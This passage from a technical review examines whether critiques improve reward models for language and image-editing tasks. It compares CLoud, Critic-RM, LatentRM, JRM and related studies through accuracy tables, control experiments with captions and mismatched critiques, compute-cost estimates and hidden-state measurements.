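Llama 3.1 405B both wrote the critiques and chose the better response in each training pair. CLoud could therefore have learned the standards behind the labels from the critiques, in addition to using them to reason before scoring. If humans had labeled the pairs and a separate model had written the critiques, the critiques might have matched the labels less closely.

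Critic-RM doesn't need a larger model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write ten critiques of each response and give a score from 1 to 10 with every critique. They kept a preference pair only if the preferred response had the higher average score. The same model then either summarized the critiques of each response or ranked them so that the researchers could keep the best two.

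Training lasted two epochs (passes through the data). The weight on the text loss was 1 in the first epoch, so the model learned only to write critiques. In the second epoch, it fell steadily from 1 to 0.1, while the weight on the preference loss rose from 0 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because models learn to write better when they repeatedly see varied critiques, whereas reward models tend to overfit when they see the same preferences more than once. A constant weight and the reverse schedule both gave lower accuracy.

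They also retrained the competing methods on their own data, with the same backbone. These are the results on RewardBench when the model reads one critique per response:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar reward model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Critiques as input (Ye and colleagues) | 97.5 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
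| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM's overall gains are 3.2 and 4.1 points (the paper's figures of 3.7 and 4.7 percent are relative increases). CLoud's gain is only 1.2 points, about a fifth of the gain originally reported for CLoud at the same size. The two versions of CLoud differed in both training data and backbone. The original started from a base model, and this one from a model that already followed instructions. Ye and colleagues' results with Command R show a similar pattern.

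The gains by category don't fit well with the view that critiques work as reasoning. Safety accounts for most of Critic-RM's overall gain, with increases of more than 10 points. In the reasoning category, Critic-RM gained 0.9 and 2.6 points, and CLoud scored slightly below the plain model. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised CLoud's reasoning accuracy to 89.3 percent, only 1.3 points above the plain model's.

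Some of Critic-RM's lead may come from cleaner data. Its filter removes pairs where the model's scores contradict the human label, and Yu and colleagues found that removing noisy pairs improved the plain reward model too. Even so, Critic-RM trained on only a tenth of the pairs reached 87.5 to 87.7 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the plain model on the same tenth and 86.4 percent on all of them.

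### How much the score depends on the critique

A model may write a critique and still base its score mostly on the response, which is also an input to the reward head. Ankner and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether this happens. They trained a version of CLoud's reward head on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own. At scoring time, this version used its own critiques, which differed from those in training. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion.

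The smaller model therefore ended up about a point below the plain reward model, even though it had learned to predict critiques in both stages of training. If CLoud's gain came mainly from the text loss improving the backbone, this version should have kept much of it. The loss of accuracy shows that the reward head uses the critique. But an unfamiliar kind of critique can make the head less accurate, which could hide an improvement in the backbone.

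Averaging over several critiques had little effect. With up to 16 critiques per response, accuracy on reasoning problems rose by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one, with no consistent gain in other categories. Only solutions of one or two sentences benefited reliably. Accuracy on longer solutions declined beyond eight critiques, although these should offer the most steps to check. Either the critiques of a response shared the same mistakes, or the score didn't vary much with the critique.

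In one of the paper's examples, the model ranks two solutions correctly despite writing a poor critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the answer is −2. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model gave the correct solution a score of 0.0027 and a solution that ended in −1 a score of −0.0149. Its critique of the wrong solution missed the error, first calling both of that solution's candidate answers valid and then calling −1 the only valid one. The critique's algebra can't explain the lower score, but its tone might, since the model asked for more explanation and verification. The reward head may instead have detected the error directly from the response.

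### The comparison that is missing

A model like CLoud can improve on a plain reward model in two ways. Training on critiques may improve the backbone, and reading a critique may improve the score further. With $A_{\text{plain}}$ for the plain model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ for the jointly trained model's accuracy when it scores without and with a critique, the total gain is

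$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{plain}} = \big(A_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{plain}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The first term on the right is the benefit of a training-only critique, and the second is the benefit of writing one before scoring. The papers on CLoud and Critic-RM report only the total. Neither tests the jointly trained model without its critique, so they can't show which term is larger.

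Their other experiments don't fill the gap. Ankner and colleagues varied $\lambda$ but never set it to zero, which would have removed the text loss from the last stage. They also write that the joint loss helps prevent overfitting, so they expected at least some of its benefit to come from training. The Critic-RM ablations cover the weight schedule, the number of epochs and critique filtering.

A fair test would train two reward heads on one backbone, one using the hidden state at the end of the response and the other using the hidden state at the end of the critique. Causal attention keeps the critique out of the first head's input, so both scores could come from the same sequence. A plain reward model trained on the same pairs would provide a third score for comparison. This would be fairer than deleting the critique from a finished CLoud model, and it would need no critiques beyond those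 that CLoud or Critic-RM already uses.

### Separate networks for writing and scoring

LatentRM (Lee et al., 2026) more cleanly isolates the benefit of reading a critique, because one network writes the critique and another scores the responses. Both start as copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but don't share weights. The writer, or generator, receives a prompt with all the candidate responses, sets out criteria, then evaluates each response and writes a score for it. The scorer reads this text and computes its own score for each response from the hidden state just before the written score.

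Let $x$ be the prompt and responses, $z$ the generated reasoning and $y$ the correct ranking. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ and the scorer's weights $\varphi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two responses. For each prompt, the generator writes eight versions of its reasoning. Training makes a version more likely if it leads the scorer to give the correct ranking a higher probability than the average version does. The scorer trains on the same eight versions.

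Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with an ordinary scalar reward model, a generative reward model and a multitask model. The multitask model has the same two networks as LatentRM, but its generator is trained to write accurate scores and receives no signal from the scorer. The table shows each model's rank correlation on familiar data. Rank correlation is the share of response pairs the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

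| Type of prompt | Scalar | Generative | Multitask | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.655 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Adversarial | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.866 | 0.887 |

Despite the multitask model's name, training its generator doesn't change the scorer's weights. The model therefore doesn't test what a text loss does to a shared backbone, and its lead over the scalar model can't come from features that a text loss preserved or taught in the scorer. The extra accuracy must come from what the scorer reads, so this comparison is better evidence for writing the critique before scoring than anything in the CLoud or Critic-RM experiments.

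The gains also appear where this view would lead us to expect them. On out-of-distribution tests, accuracy on RM-Bench's math pairs rose from 71.1 percent with the scalar model to 90.9 percent with LatentRM, and accuracy on the math part of PPE Correctness rose from 76.1 to 92.7 percent. Code accuracy improved by only about 2 points on each benchmark.

However, this result is confounded because the scalar model scores each response alone, while the other models see all the candidates together. Comparing several solutions to a math problem can reveal the right answer even without written reasoning, because correct solutions agree with each other and wrong ones often don't. Testing a scalar model that reads all the candidates but writes nothing would show how much of the gain comes from seeing the candidates together.

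The scalar model did best on safety. Each safety prompt has two responses, so its correlation of 0.929 means it ordered 96.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 93.8 percent for the multitask model and 92.5 percent for LatentRM. The gap between the scalar model and LatentRM is about 19 of the 480 test pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM did worse because its training focused on chat and mathematics, which supplied 70 percent of the data. This explanation is incomplete, since the scalar model trained on the same mixture. Reasoning may add errors when a direct judgment is already reliable. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, LatentRM scored slightly higher than the scalar model, 95.1 percent to 94.8, but the scalar model did better on PPE's instruction-following pairs, 64.1 percent to 55.4.

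Another analysis suggests that LatentRM's scorer does more than repeat the generator's written scores. When those scores put the responses in the wrong order, the scorer often ranked them correctly, and did so more often than the multitask model's scorer. It may have used other parts of the reasoning or the responses directly.

### Human-written critiques

The studies that have used human-written critiques all involve models that write when they judge.

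In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators rank responses to questions about images and videos and explain their rankings in writing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that, like CLoud, writes a critique before scoring. The annotators' explanations were accurate but terse, so the researchers instructed GPT-4o to expand them into critiques without adding new judgments.

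The main measure was the share of test questions for which the model ordered every pair of responses correctly. It was about 50 percent without critiques, 5 points higher with the original notes as training targets, and 17 points higher with the expanded ones. The paper calls the gain from the original notes not significant, which is reasonable for such a small test, with only 10 questions from each category. If these are the five categories in the paper's breakdown of the data, the test had 50 questions and the measure has a standard error of about 7 points.

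In the most striking result, the share of fully correct rankings rose to about 90 percent when the finished model read the human notes instead of its own critiques before scoring. The reward head thus depends heavily on the critique, and better critiques would make it much more accurate. But the annotators who wrote the notes had also decided the rankings, so the notes may have revealed the answers. The result is therefore an upper limit on what reading a critique could achieve, and a model that has to judge for itself may never come near it.

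Terse notes could be poor targets because they contain too little, or because their style is hard for a language model to imitate. Expanding them changes both the content and the style. It also reintroduces the stronger model's influence, since GPT-4o may have added knowledge despite its instructions.

Two systems from 2026 use human critiques to reward good reasoning instead of having the model imitate them word for word. RM-NLHF, the system in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewards a generative reward model for critiques that resemble human ones. A second model learns to predict this reward for examples without a human critique. EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, checks each critique against a list of key points. If the critique covers $m$ points correctly, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its quality is

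$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with two correct points, one omission and one error scores 0.57.

Li and colleagues tested several methods on the same two backbones. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. "Verdicts only" means reinforcement learning that rewards a correct choice and checks the critique only for format.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
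| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Verdicts only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Imitation, the method most like a text loss, helped one backbone and hurt the other. Its lower scores partly reflect less data, since it used only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while the three methods below it in the table used 60,000 preference pairs. RM-NLHF did about as well as training on verdicts only. EnGRICH gained about 3 points over verdicts only, but a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned the human critiques into key points for training, so the gain doesn't show that human critiques are enough on their own.

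A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a sound critique. With the Gemma backbone, Li and colleagues found that 17 percent of EnGRICH's correct verdicts came with critiques whose core arguments largely disagreed with those in the human critiques. This rose to 26 percent when they removed the reward for critique quality. Choosing between two responses is easy enough that a model can often be right for the wrong reasons, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that the written reasoning caused the improvement.

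These results are a reason for caution about using human critiques only in training, but they don't show whether it would work. A model that imitates terse notes will write terse notes, which give it little information to base a score on. A training-only critique avoids this problem because the score isn't computed from it. The method could still fail if the notes contain too little for the backbone to learn from.

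### The cost of a 300-token critique

A critique of 300 tokens is realistic, since assessments of response pairs averaged roughly 270 to 305 tokens in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Suppose a reward model with 8 billion parameters scores a prompt and response totaling 600 tokens. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations.

| | Score only | Critique, then score |
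|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 600 | 900 |
| Operations | 9.6 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| Forward passes in sequence | 1 | 301 |
| Time for one response | 0.024 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The critique adds only 50 percent to the arithmetic but makes scoring about 60 times slower, because each written token requires its own pass through the model. Each pass loads all the weights from memory, which is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The times in the table assume a processor that loads 3.2 terabytes per second and performs 400 trillion operations per second on the input. At that loading speed, each pass takes 5 milliseconds.

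Scoring many responses together reduces the penalty, because one load of the weights can serve all of them. With large batches, the extra processor time per response falls toward the 50 percent increase in arithmetic, but stays above it because the processor must also store and reread the hidden information for every response in progress. The delay remains, since the 300 passes must still run one after another. In reinforcement learning, it recurs at every step where training has to wait for the scores.

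Writing several critiques per response multiplies the number of tokens the model must generate. Critic-RM's best result on RewardBench, 91.0 percent, used 32 critiques per response and was only 0.5 points higher than its result with one. At 300 tokens per critique, 32 critiques would take 9,600 tokens for a single score, and choosing the best of 16 responses would take 153,600. Yu and colleagues list the longer scoring time among their method's limitations.

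The extra time could instead be used to run a larger reward model. A plain 70-billion-parameter model needs 84 trillion operations for the same 600 tokens, almost six times as many as the small model with its critique. But it needs only one pass, which would take about 0.2 seconds of processor time under the same assumptions. Ankner and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model beat the plain 70-billion-parameter one on RewardBench's chat and safety categories. For those categories, writing a critique was the better choice when total computation was limited, and the larger plain model would be preferable only if scores were needed quickly.

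## Whether the text must evaluate, and match, the example

The preservation and content views differ on which kinds of text will improve a scalar reward model. In the table, "full gain" means the improvement from training on critiques written to fit a known score, compared with training without a text loss.

| Text the model learns to predict | Preservation view | Content view |
|---|---|---|
| None | No gain | No gain |
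| Unrelated text | Most of the gain | No gain |
| Neutral description of the example | Most of the gain | Little gain, unless the description reveals quality |
| Mismatched critique | Most of the gain, unless the mismatch does damage | No gain, possibly a loss |
| Critique written without the score | Full gain | Most of the gain, if the critic is accurate |
| Critique written to fit the score | Full gain | Full gain |

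Both views could be partly right. A neutral description would then bring some of the gain, and a critique would bring more.

### JRM's five training signals

JRM's control experiment covers every row of this table except unrelated text. Yang, Long and colleagues trained five versions of the model on the same 200,000 examples, keeping the images, preference labels and architecture fixed and changing only the text.

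For the captions, GPT-5 received both images and the editing instruction. It wrote a short description of the images and the main visible change, and was told not to judge the result. For the mismatched version, the researchers shuffled JRM's own critiques among the training examples. For the score-free version, GPT-5 wrote new critiques from the images and the instruction alone, again with a box around each edited region.

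| Text | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Share of full gain, EditReward-Bench | Share of full gain, MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Captions | 82.3 | 67.1 | 53% | 46% |
| Mismatched critiques | 68.3 | 59.2 | −185% | −146% |
| Score-free critiques | 84.0 | 68.2 | 81% | 73% |
| Critiques written to fit the score | 85.1 | 69.3 | 100% | 100% |

Yang, Long and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from evaluation that matches the particular example, and this has reasonable support. They also conclude from the drop with mismatched critiques that the gain doesn't come from arbitrary text or random regularization, but that doesn't follow.

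### Why mismatched critiques do harm

Mismatched critiques were not a neutral control. They lowered accuracy on EditReward-Bench by 10.9 points from about 79 percent, nearly twice as much as matched critiques raised it. The text loss may have preserved useful features in this version too, while the mismatch did greater damage. For example, if preserving those features raised accuracy by 3 points, the mismatch lowered it by about 14.

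Mismatched critiques most likely cause the damage by training the backbone to ignore the images. In pretraining, the text that accompanies an image is usually about that image, but here a critique of a repainted car can follow a photograph of two dogs. The language head then predicts the critique better if it relies less on the photograph.

An extension of the toy case with length and correctness shows how this could reach the score. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, and let $a_2$ be the backbone's scale for correctness, as before. The language head multiplies this feature by $u$ to predict whether the text is favorable ($t = 1$) or unfavorable ($t = -1$). With a squared error as the text loss, and equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable texts, the average loss is

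$$\text{matched } (t = c):\ (1 - u a_2)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{mismatched:}\ 1 + (u a_2)^2$$

Suppose pretraining has produced $u = a_2 = 1$. The matched loss is then zero, and if preference training shrinks $a_2$, the text loss pushes it back up. The mismatched loss is 2 and falls only if $u a_2$ shrinks, so training reduces both factors. If $a_2$ falls to 1/2 while the scale of length stays at 1, the share of the score due to correctness drops from 1/2 to 1/5.

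The preference loss may resist this change, but it could easily be too weak. The JRM paper doesn't give the text-loss weight for the control versions. If it was 0.7, as in JRM itself, the preference loss had less than half the weight of the text loss.

Memorization could add to the damage. Training lasted ten epochs, so a model with 8 billion parameters could have memorized which critique went with which images. Memorization would favor features that identify individual images, which are of little use for judging new images.

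False verdicts are a less convincing explanation. If the four possible scores were equally common, three quarters of the shuffled critiques would justify the wrong score. But after random shuffling, the preferred image receives the better critique as often as the rejected one does, so the false verdicts add noise without consistently favoring the wrong image.

Two more controls would help separate these causes. Shuffling critiques only among images with the same score would keep the verdicts right but make the details wrong. Shuffling captions would mismatch text and images without introducing any verdicts. If shuffled captions also lowered accuracy, false verdicts couldn't be the whole explanation.

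### What captions leave in

Captions recovered about half of the gain, but preservation may not account for all of that half, because the captions still mention the edit. If the instruction is to replace apples with oranges and the caption describes a bowl of pears, comparing the two shows that the edit failed, even though the caption contains no judgment. The content view therefore also predicts some gain from captions, and the general effect of predicting text could account for less than half of the gain.

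It could also be larger, because the captions are short and longer descriptions might protect more of the pretrained network. The critiques also contain the coordinates of the edited regions, and learning to predict these could make the backbone better at locating objects without teaching it anything about quality. Critiques beat captions by 2.8 and 2.2 points, and evaluation, length and coordinates could each have contributed.

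A fairer control would use neutral descriptions of the same length as the critiques, with the same boxes. The paper reports only overall accuracy for the control versions, so separate results for instruction following and visual quality would also be informative. A caption can reveal that an edit failed, but it is unlikely to include a distorted face or an inconsistent shadow. If captions helped only with instruction following, their gain would probably come from what they reveal about the edit.

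### Critiques written without the score

JRM's standard critiques justify a given score, so they might work mainly by restating that score in words. The score-free version, which tests this, still achieved 81 and 73 percent of the gain.

GPT-5 judged these edits less accurately than the reward model trained without any text loss, but training on GPT-5's critiques, with no scores in them, improved the reward model. This fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-5's critiques can contain useful details even when its overall verdicts are mediocre.

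The comparison with captions is less favorable, with score-free critiques ahead by only 1.7 points on EditReward-Bench and 1.1 on MMRB2. Adding the score brought another 1.1 points on each benchmark, so knowing the score could account for 40 to 50 percent of the difference between captions and JRM's standard critiques. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The standard critiques came from separate prompts for instruction following and visual quality, while the published score-free prompt covers both in one critique.

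In MATH-Minos, withholding the correct labels from GPT-4 removed most of the gain. The difference may come from the kind of mistake a critic makes. A critic that misjudges a step in a proof gives the model a wrong label for that step, while one that overrates an edited image may still describe its flaws accurately.

### How much the results could vary by chance

Yang, Long and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs for these five versions, but their sweep over text-loss weights gives a rough sense of which differences are large. Score-free critiques did about as well as the standard critiques did at weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Withholding the score therefore made no more difference than a moderate change in the weight, and one run of each version can't establish that the score matters.

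The evidence that critiques work better than captions is somewhat stronger. All four models in the sweep that trained on critiques beat the caption model on both benchmarks, by at least 0.9 points on the first and 1.2 on the second. The harm from mismatched critiques is much larger than any difference within the sweep, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless that training run failed outright.

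### Why unrelated text could still help GRM

GRM gained from predicting passages unrelated to its prompts and responses. Yang, Ding and colleagues took those passages from a separate pretraining dataset, so no response came before them, and the model could predict them without learning to ignore a response. This may explain why they didn't do the harm that mismatched critiques did. In the toy case, the loss on such a passage doesn't involve $a_2$.

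The passages also resemble the text used to pretrain language models, so their loss starts low, and keeping it low holds the backbone near its original state. A pretrained model assigns a low probability to a critique unrelated to the preceding images, so the backbone must change to lower the loss. A text loss can preserve a network only if the network already predicts the text well in its context. On this more careful version of the preservation view, mismatched critiques were never likely to help, so their failure is weak evidence against it.

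GRM's text loss also has far less weight than JRM's, and in the main experiments LoRA limited how much training on any text could change the backbone.

JRM could be trained on the same critiques as separate sequences, with no images before them. If the preservation view is right, this version should do at least as well as the model without a text loss. If it did worse, the large weight on the text loss would be a more likely cause of the harm than the mismatch.

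### Shuffled tasks in small networks

The shuffle test is much older than reward models. Caruana used it in *Multitask Learning* (1997) to find out why a neural network often learns one task better when it also learns related ones. One of his networks identified pneumonia patients at low risk of dying. During training, it also predicted the results of lab tests that would not yet be available when doctors used the network. This extra task reduced errors by about 6 to 12 percent.

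The laboratory results had the same role as training-only critiques. Caruana also tried predicting the missing results and using the predictions as extra inputs, much as CLoud's reward head uses its own critique, but this did not help as much.

Caruana knew that extra outputs might help for reasons unrelated to their content. They could add useful noise, speed up learning in the first layer, or take up capacity the network would otherwise use to overfit. To test all of these at once, he shuffled the extra targets among the training examples, which kept their distribution the same but removed any relation to the inputs. Performance fell to about the level of a network trained on the main task alone. He concluded that the benefit had come from the information in the extra targets.

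This inference is stronger than the one from JRM because the shuffled targets brought Caruana's networks back to the baseline, not far below it. A small general benefit and a small cost could still have canceled out. Shuffled tasks also use up capacity, so he compared networks of many sizes and found that capacity didn't explain the gain.

Caruana's result carries over to the content view but not to the preservation view. His networks started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features for an extra task to preserve or damage. They could also keep an unrelated task separate from the main one, since in a network he trained on 120 artificial functions, outputs with no variables in common tended to use different hidden units. A language model's critique, by contrast, passes through the same pretrained layers that produce the score.

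Random targets can also regularize a network. Nakhleh (2024) trained small networks on a main task and on extra targets of random noise. The main output was smoother, on average, than with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A smoother function isn't always more accurate, but the result shows that targets without content can change what a network learns for its main task.

### Agents that predict explanations

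*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested mismatched text on reinforcement learning agents. Each agent had to choose, from four objects in a simulated room, the one that was unique in some respect, such as color or texture. During training, the agent also learned to predict short explanations of the objects' properties and of why a choice was right or wrong. It received no explanations during testing.

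Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90 percent of the time. Agents trained without explanations did worse, and performed close to chance in a three-dimensional version. All agents in the two-dimensional version also learned to reconstruct the images they saw. This wasn't enough to learn the task, even though the images contained far more information than the explanations.

In one control, the researchers used explanations that fitted the room but had nothing to do with what the agent did. In the basic two-dimensional task, agents trained with these eventually did about as well as agents trained with full explanations, but they learned much more slowly. In harder tasks, where agents had to run experiments to find out which feature mattered, these explanations didn't help. In another control, the researchers drew explanations at random from all possible ones, to check whether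 predicting any structured text acts as regularization. Random explanations were no better than no explanations in any experiment.

JRM's results follow a similar order, except that mismatched text harmed JRM. Explanations that fit only the room are comparable to captions, since they describe the example without evaluating the choice, and both brought part of the benefit. Random explanations did not help the agents but were not clearly harmful. This fits the account of JRM's losses given above, because the agents had no pretrained link between images and language for mismatched text to disrupt.

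Another of their experiments resembles the toy case with length and correctness. In training, the right object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In testing, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents without explanations tended to choose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time. The rewards were the same in every case, so the content of the explanations determined which feature the agents relied on.

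This is some of the best evidence that predicting text can teach a network what to judge, but it is a limited guide to reward models. The explanations came from templates, and each control used only three training runs. Because the agents began without pretraining, the experiments can't show whether unrelated text would preserve what a model learned in pretraining.

### Words that repeat the label

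As another control, the scrambling experiments in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* replaced each rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer, according to a standard measure of word similarity. A further version kept only the 15 tokens of each rationale that most influenced a model's answer. The table averages the results for the same three small language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

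| Text after the answer | Average accuracy | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 0% |
| Full rationale | 73.2 | 100% |
| Rationale with its words scrambled | 72.0 | 86% |
| The 15 most influential tokens of the rationale | 74.2 | 112% |
| The 15 words closest to the answer | 64.8 | 0% |

Scrambled rationales brought 86 percent of the gain, while lists of words similar to the answer brought none. Neither is normal prose, so neither should do much to preserve a model's command of language. But a rationale contains words that connect the question to its answer, whereas the similar words depend only on the answer. By analogy, a critique that only restated the score in other words would probably add little to a reward model.

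The researchers never swapped rationales between questions, so they didn't test mismatched text. Unlike in a scalar reward model, the language head that learns the rationale in their models also produces the answer. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, where preservation should matter least. The experiment therefore can't rule out a separate benefit from unrelated prose on unfamiliar data.

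### Critiques as training-only inputs

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, directly compared relevant, irrelevant and generic critiques. A language model received a problem, its own first answer and a stronger model's critique of that answer, and learned to write an improved answer. After training, it received only the problem. It therefore used critiques only during training, as JRM does, but as inputs rather than prediction targets.

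The researchers trained on about 10,000 problems and varied only the critiques. The irrelevant critiques were real critiques of answers to other problems. The generic critique was a fixed message that the answer was incorrect and needed correction. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each of three math problem sets, averaged over three training runs.

| Critique | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
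|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Irrelevant critiques did worse than the generic message on all three sets, just as in JRM mismatched critiques did worse than no text. On AMC23, training with irrelevant critiques left the model below its original score of 22.5 percent. But AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the gap between irrelevant and generic critiques is about three problems, and on AIME24 it is a third of a problem per run. On GSM8K, an easier set, all three versions scored between 85.5 and 85.7 percent.

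The comparison supports the claim that mismatched critiques can do active harm. It is weaker evidence about why they do so in JRM, because a misleading input and a misleading target affect training differently. A model can learn to ignore an unhelpful input, but a text loss penalizes it for every target token it fails to predict. Caruana and de Sa showed in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* that some features are more useful as extra outputs than as inputs. Lampinen and colleagues also found that their agents benefited greatly from predicting explanations but not from receiving them as inputs.

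Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested a model trained only to predict critiques, all of which matched their examples. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.9 to 55.6 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the model having begun to write its answers in the style of critiques. A scalar reward model writes no answers, so this problem wouldn't affect its scores. But the drop suggests that a text loss on well-matched critiques may not preserve everything the pretrained network could do.

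## What measurements of hidden states show

A text loss may preserve useful features or teach new ones. A finished model's accuracy can't show which happened, but measuring its hidden states might. For training-only critiques, the published measurements come from JRM, and they show how widely the hidden states spread but not what they represent.

### Singular values, entropy and effective rank

Suppose a reward model reads 1,000 edited images, and we stack its hidden states as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and assigns each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which measures how far the hidden states extend along that direction. If a few singular values are large and the rest are tiny, the hidden states differ in only a few ways.

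Spectral entropy and effective rank turn the whole list of singular values into one number. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives its share $p_k$, and then

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{S}$$

Here $S$ is the spectral entropy. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in use. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.64 and an effective rank of about 1.9. Singular values of 4, 3 and 3 have the same sum but give an effective rank of about 3.0, because they are nearly equal.

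Definitions of effective rank vary, so values from different papers aren't directly comparable. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, apply the formula to variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The two examples then give 1.2 and 2.9.

Isotropy measures how evenly vectors spread across all directions, with 1 as the most even. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compute it by summing $e^{c \cdot h}$ over the vectors $h$ for each main direction $c$, then dividing the smallest sum by the largest. They apply it only to the language head's weights because they consider it unreliable for a limited sample of hidden states.

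### JRM's three models

Yang, Long and colleagues measured hidden states while their reward models scored images edited by the model OmniGen2. The last column of the table is calculated from their entropy figures.

| Training text | Effective rank | Spectral entropy | Isotropy | Effective rank implied by the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.86 | 3.8472 | 0.0897 | 46.9 |
| Captions | 78.67 | 4.1023 | 0.1223 | 60.5 |
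| Critiques | 91.77 | 4.5193 | 0.1199 | 91.8 |

Training with critiques nearly doubled the effective rank of the hidden states. Effective rank is the exponential of spectral entropy, so the rise in entropy is not separate evidence. The values in the first and last rows match this formula to every reported digit.

The entropy and effective rank in the caption row don't match. An entropy of 4.1023 implies an effective rank of about 60.5, and an effective rank of 78.67 would need an entropy of 4.3653. Averaging over several layers could produce such a gap, because the average of exponentials is higher than the exponential of the average, but then the other two rows should show a gap too. One of the caption figures is probably a mistake.

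The discrepancy matters because captions are the only intermediate case. They closed 71 percent of the gap in effective rank if 78.67 is right, and 30 percent if 60.5 is right. Captions produced about half of the accuracy gain, so without knowing which figure is right, readers can't tell from the table how closely accuracy follows effective rank.

Isotropy was slightly higher for captions than for critiques, although critiques gave better accuracy. When Yang, Long and colleagues report that captions fall short of critiques, they mention only effective rank, entropy and accuracy. They don't give their formula for isotropy.

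### From wider hidden states to better scores

Yang, Long and colleagues argue that the text loss keeps the backbone from collapsing onto shallow features, and that the reward head uses the richer hidden states to make better judgments. Three models are weak evidence for this. Even if effective rank were unrelated to accuracy, ranking three models by each measure would give the same order one time in six. The most useful model to add would have been the one trained on mismatched critiques, because it was the least accurate. If its effective rank had been high, that would have shown that richer hidden states are not enough for good scores.

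A reward head also uses very little of the hidden state. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, bases every analysis on the linear head's weights $w$. Any change in $h$ perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. One model in that study has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 perpendicular directions have no effect on its score. JRM's head produces two scores, so it may use a few more directions, but a language head needs far more because it scores tens of thousands of tokens. Critiques could double the effective rank by adding directions that only the language head uses.

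The toy case with length and correctness shows that effective rank can also fail to distinguish a change that improves the scores from one that worsens them. Suppose the two features vary independently and equally across responses, so that the singular values are proportional to the features' scales. Doubling the scale of either feature reduces the effective rank from 2.0 to 1.9, even though doubling the scale of correctness made the scores better and doubling the scale of length made them worse.

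A shift shared by all hidden states can also change the effective rank if the researcher doesn't subtract the average hidden state first. *ECHO* (2026) found such shifts in language models trained on preferences, where ranking losses barely penalize them. In a reward model with a linear head, adding the same vector to every hidden state adds the same amount to every score and changes no ranking. But if the shift adds a singular value of 40 to the earlier 4, 3 and 3, the effective rank falls from 3.0 to 2.1. The JRM paper doesn't specify whether its measurements subtract the average, so a larger shift in the model without a text loss could explain part of its low effective rank.

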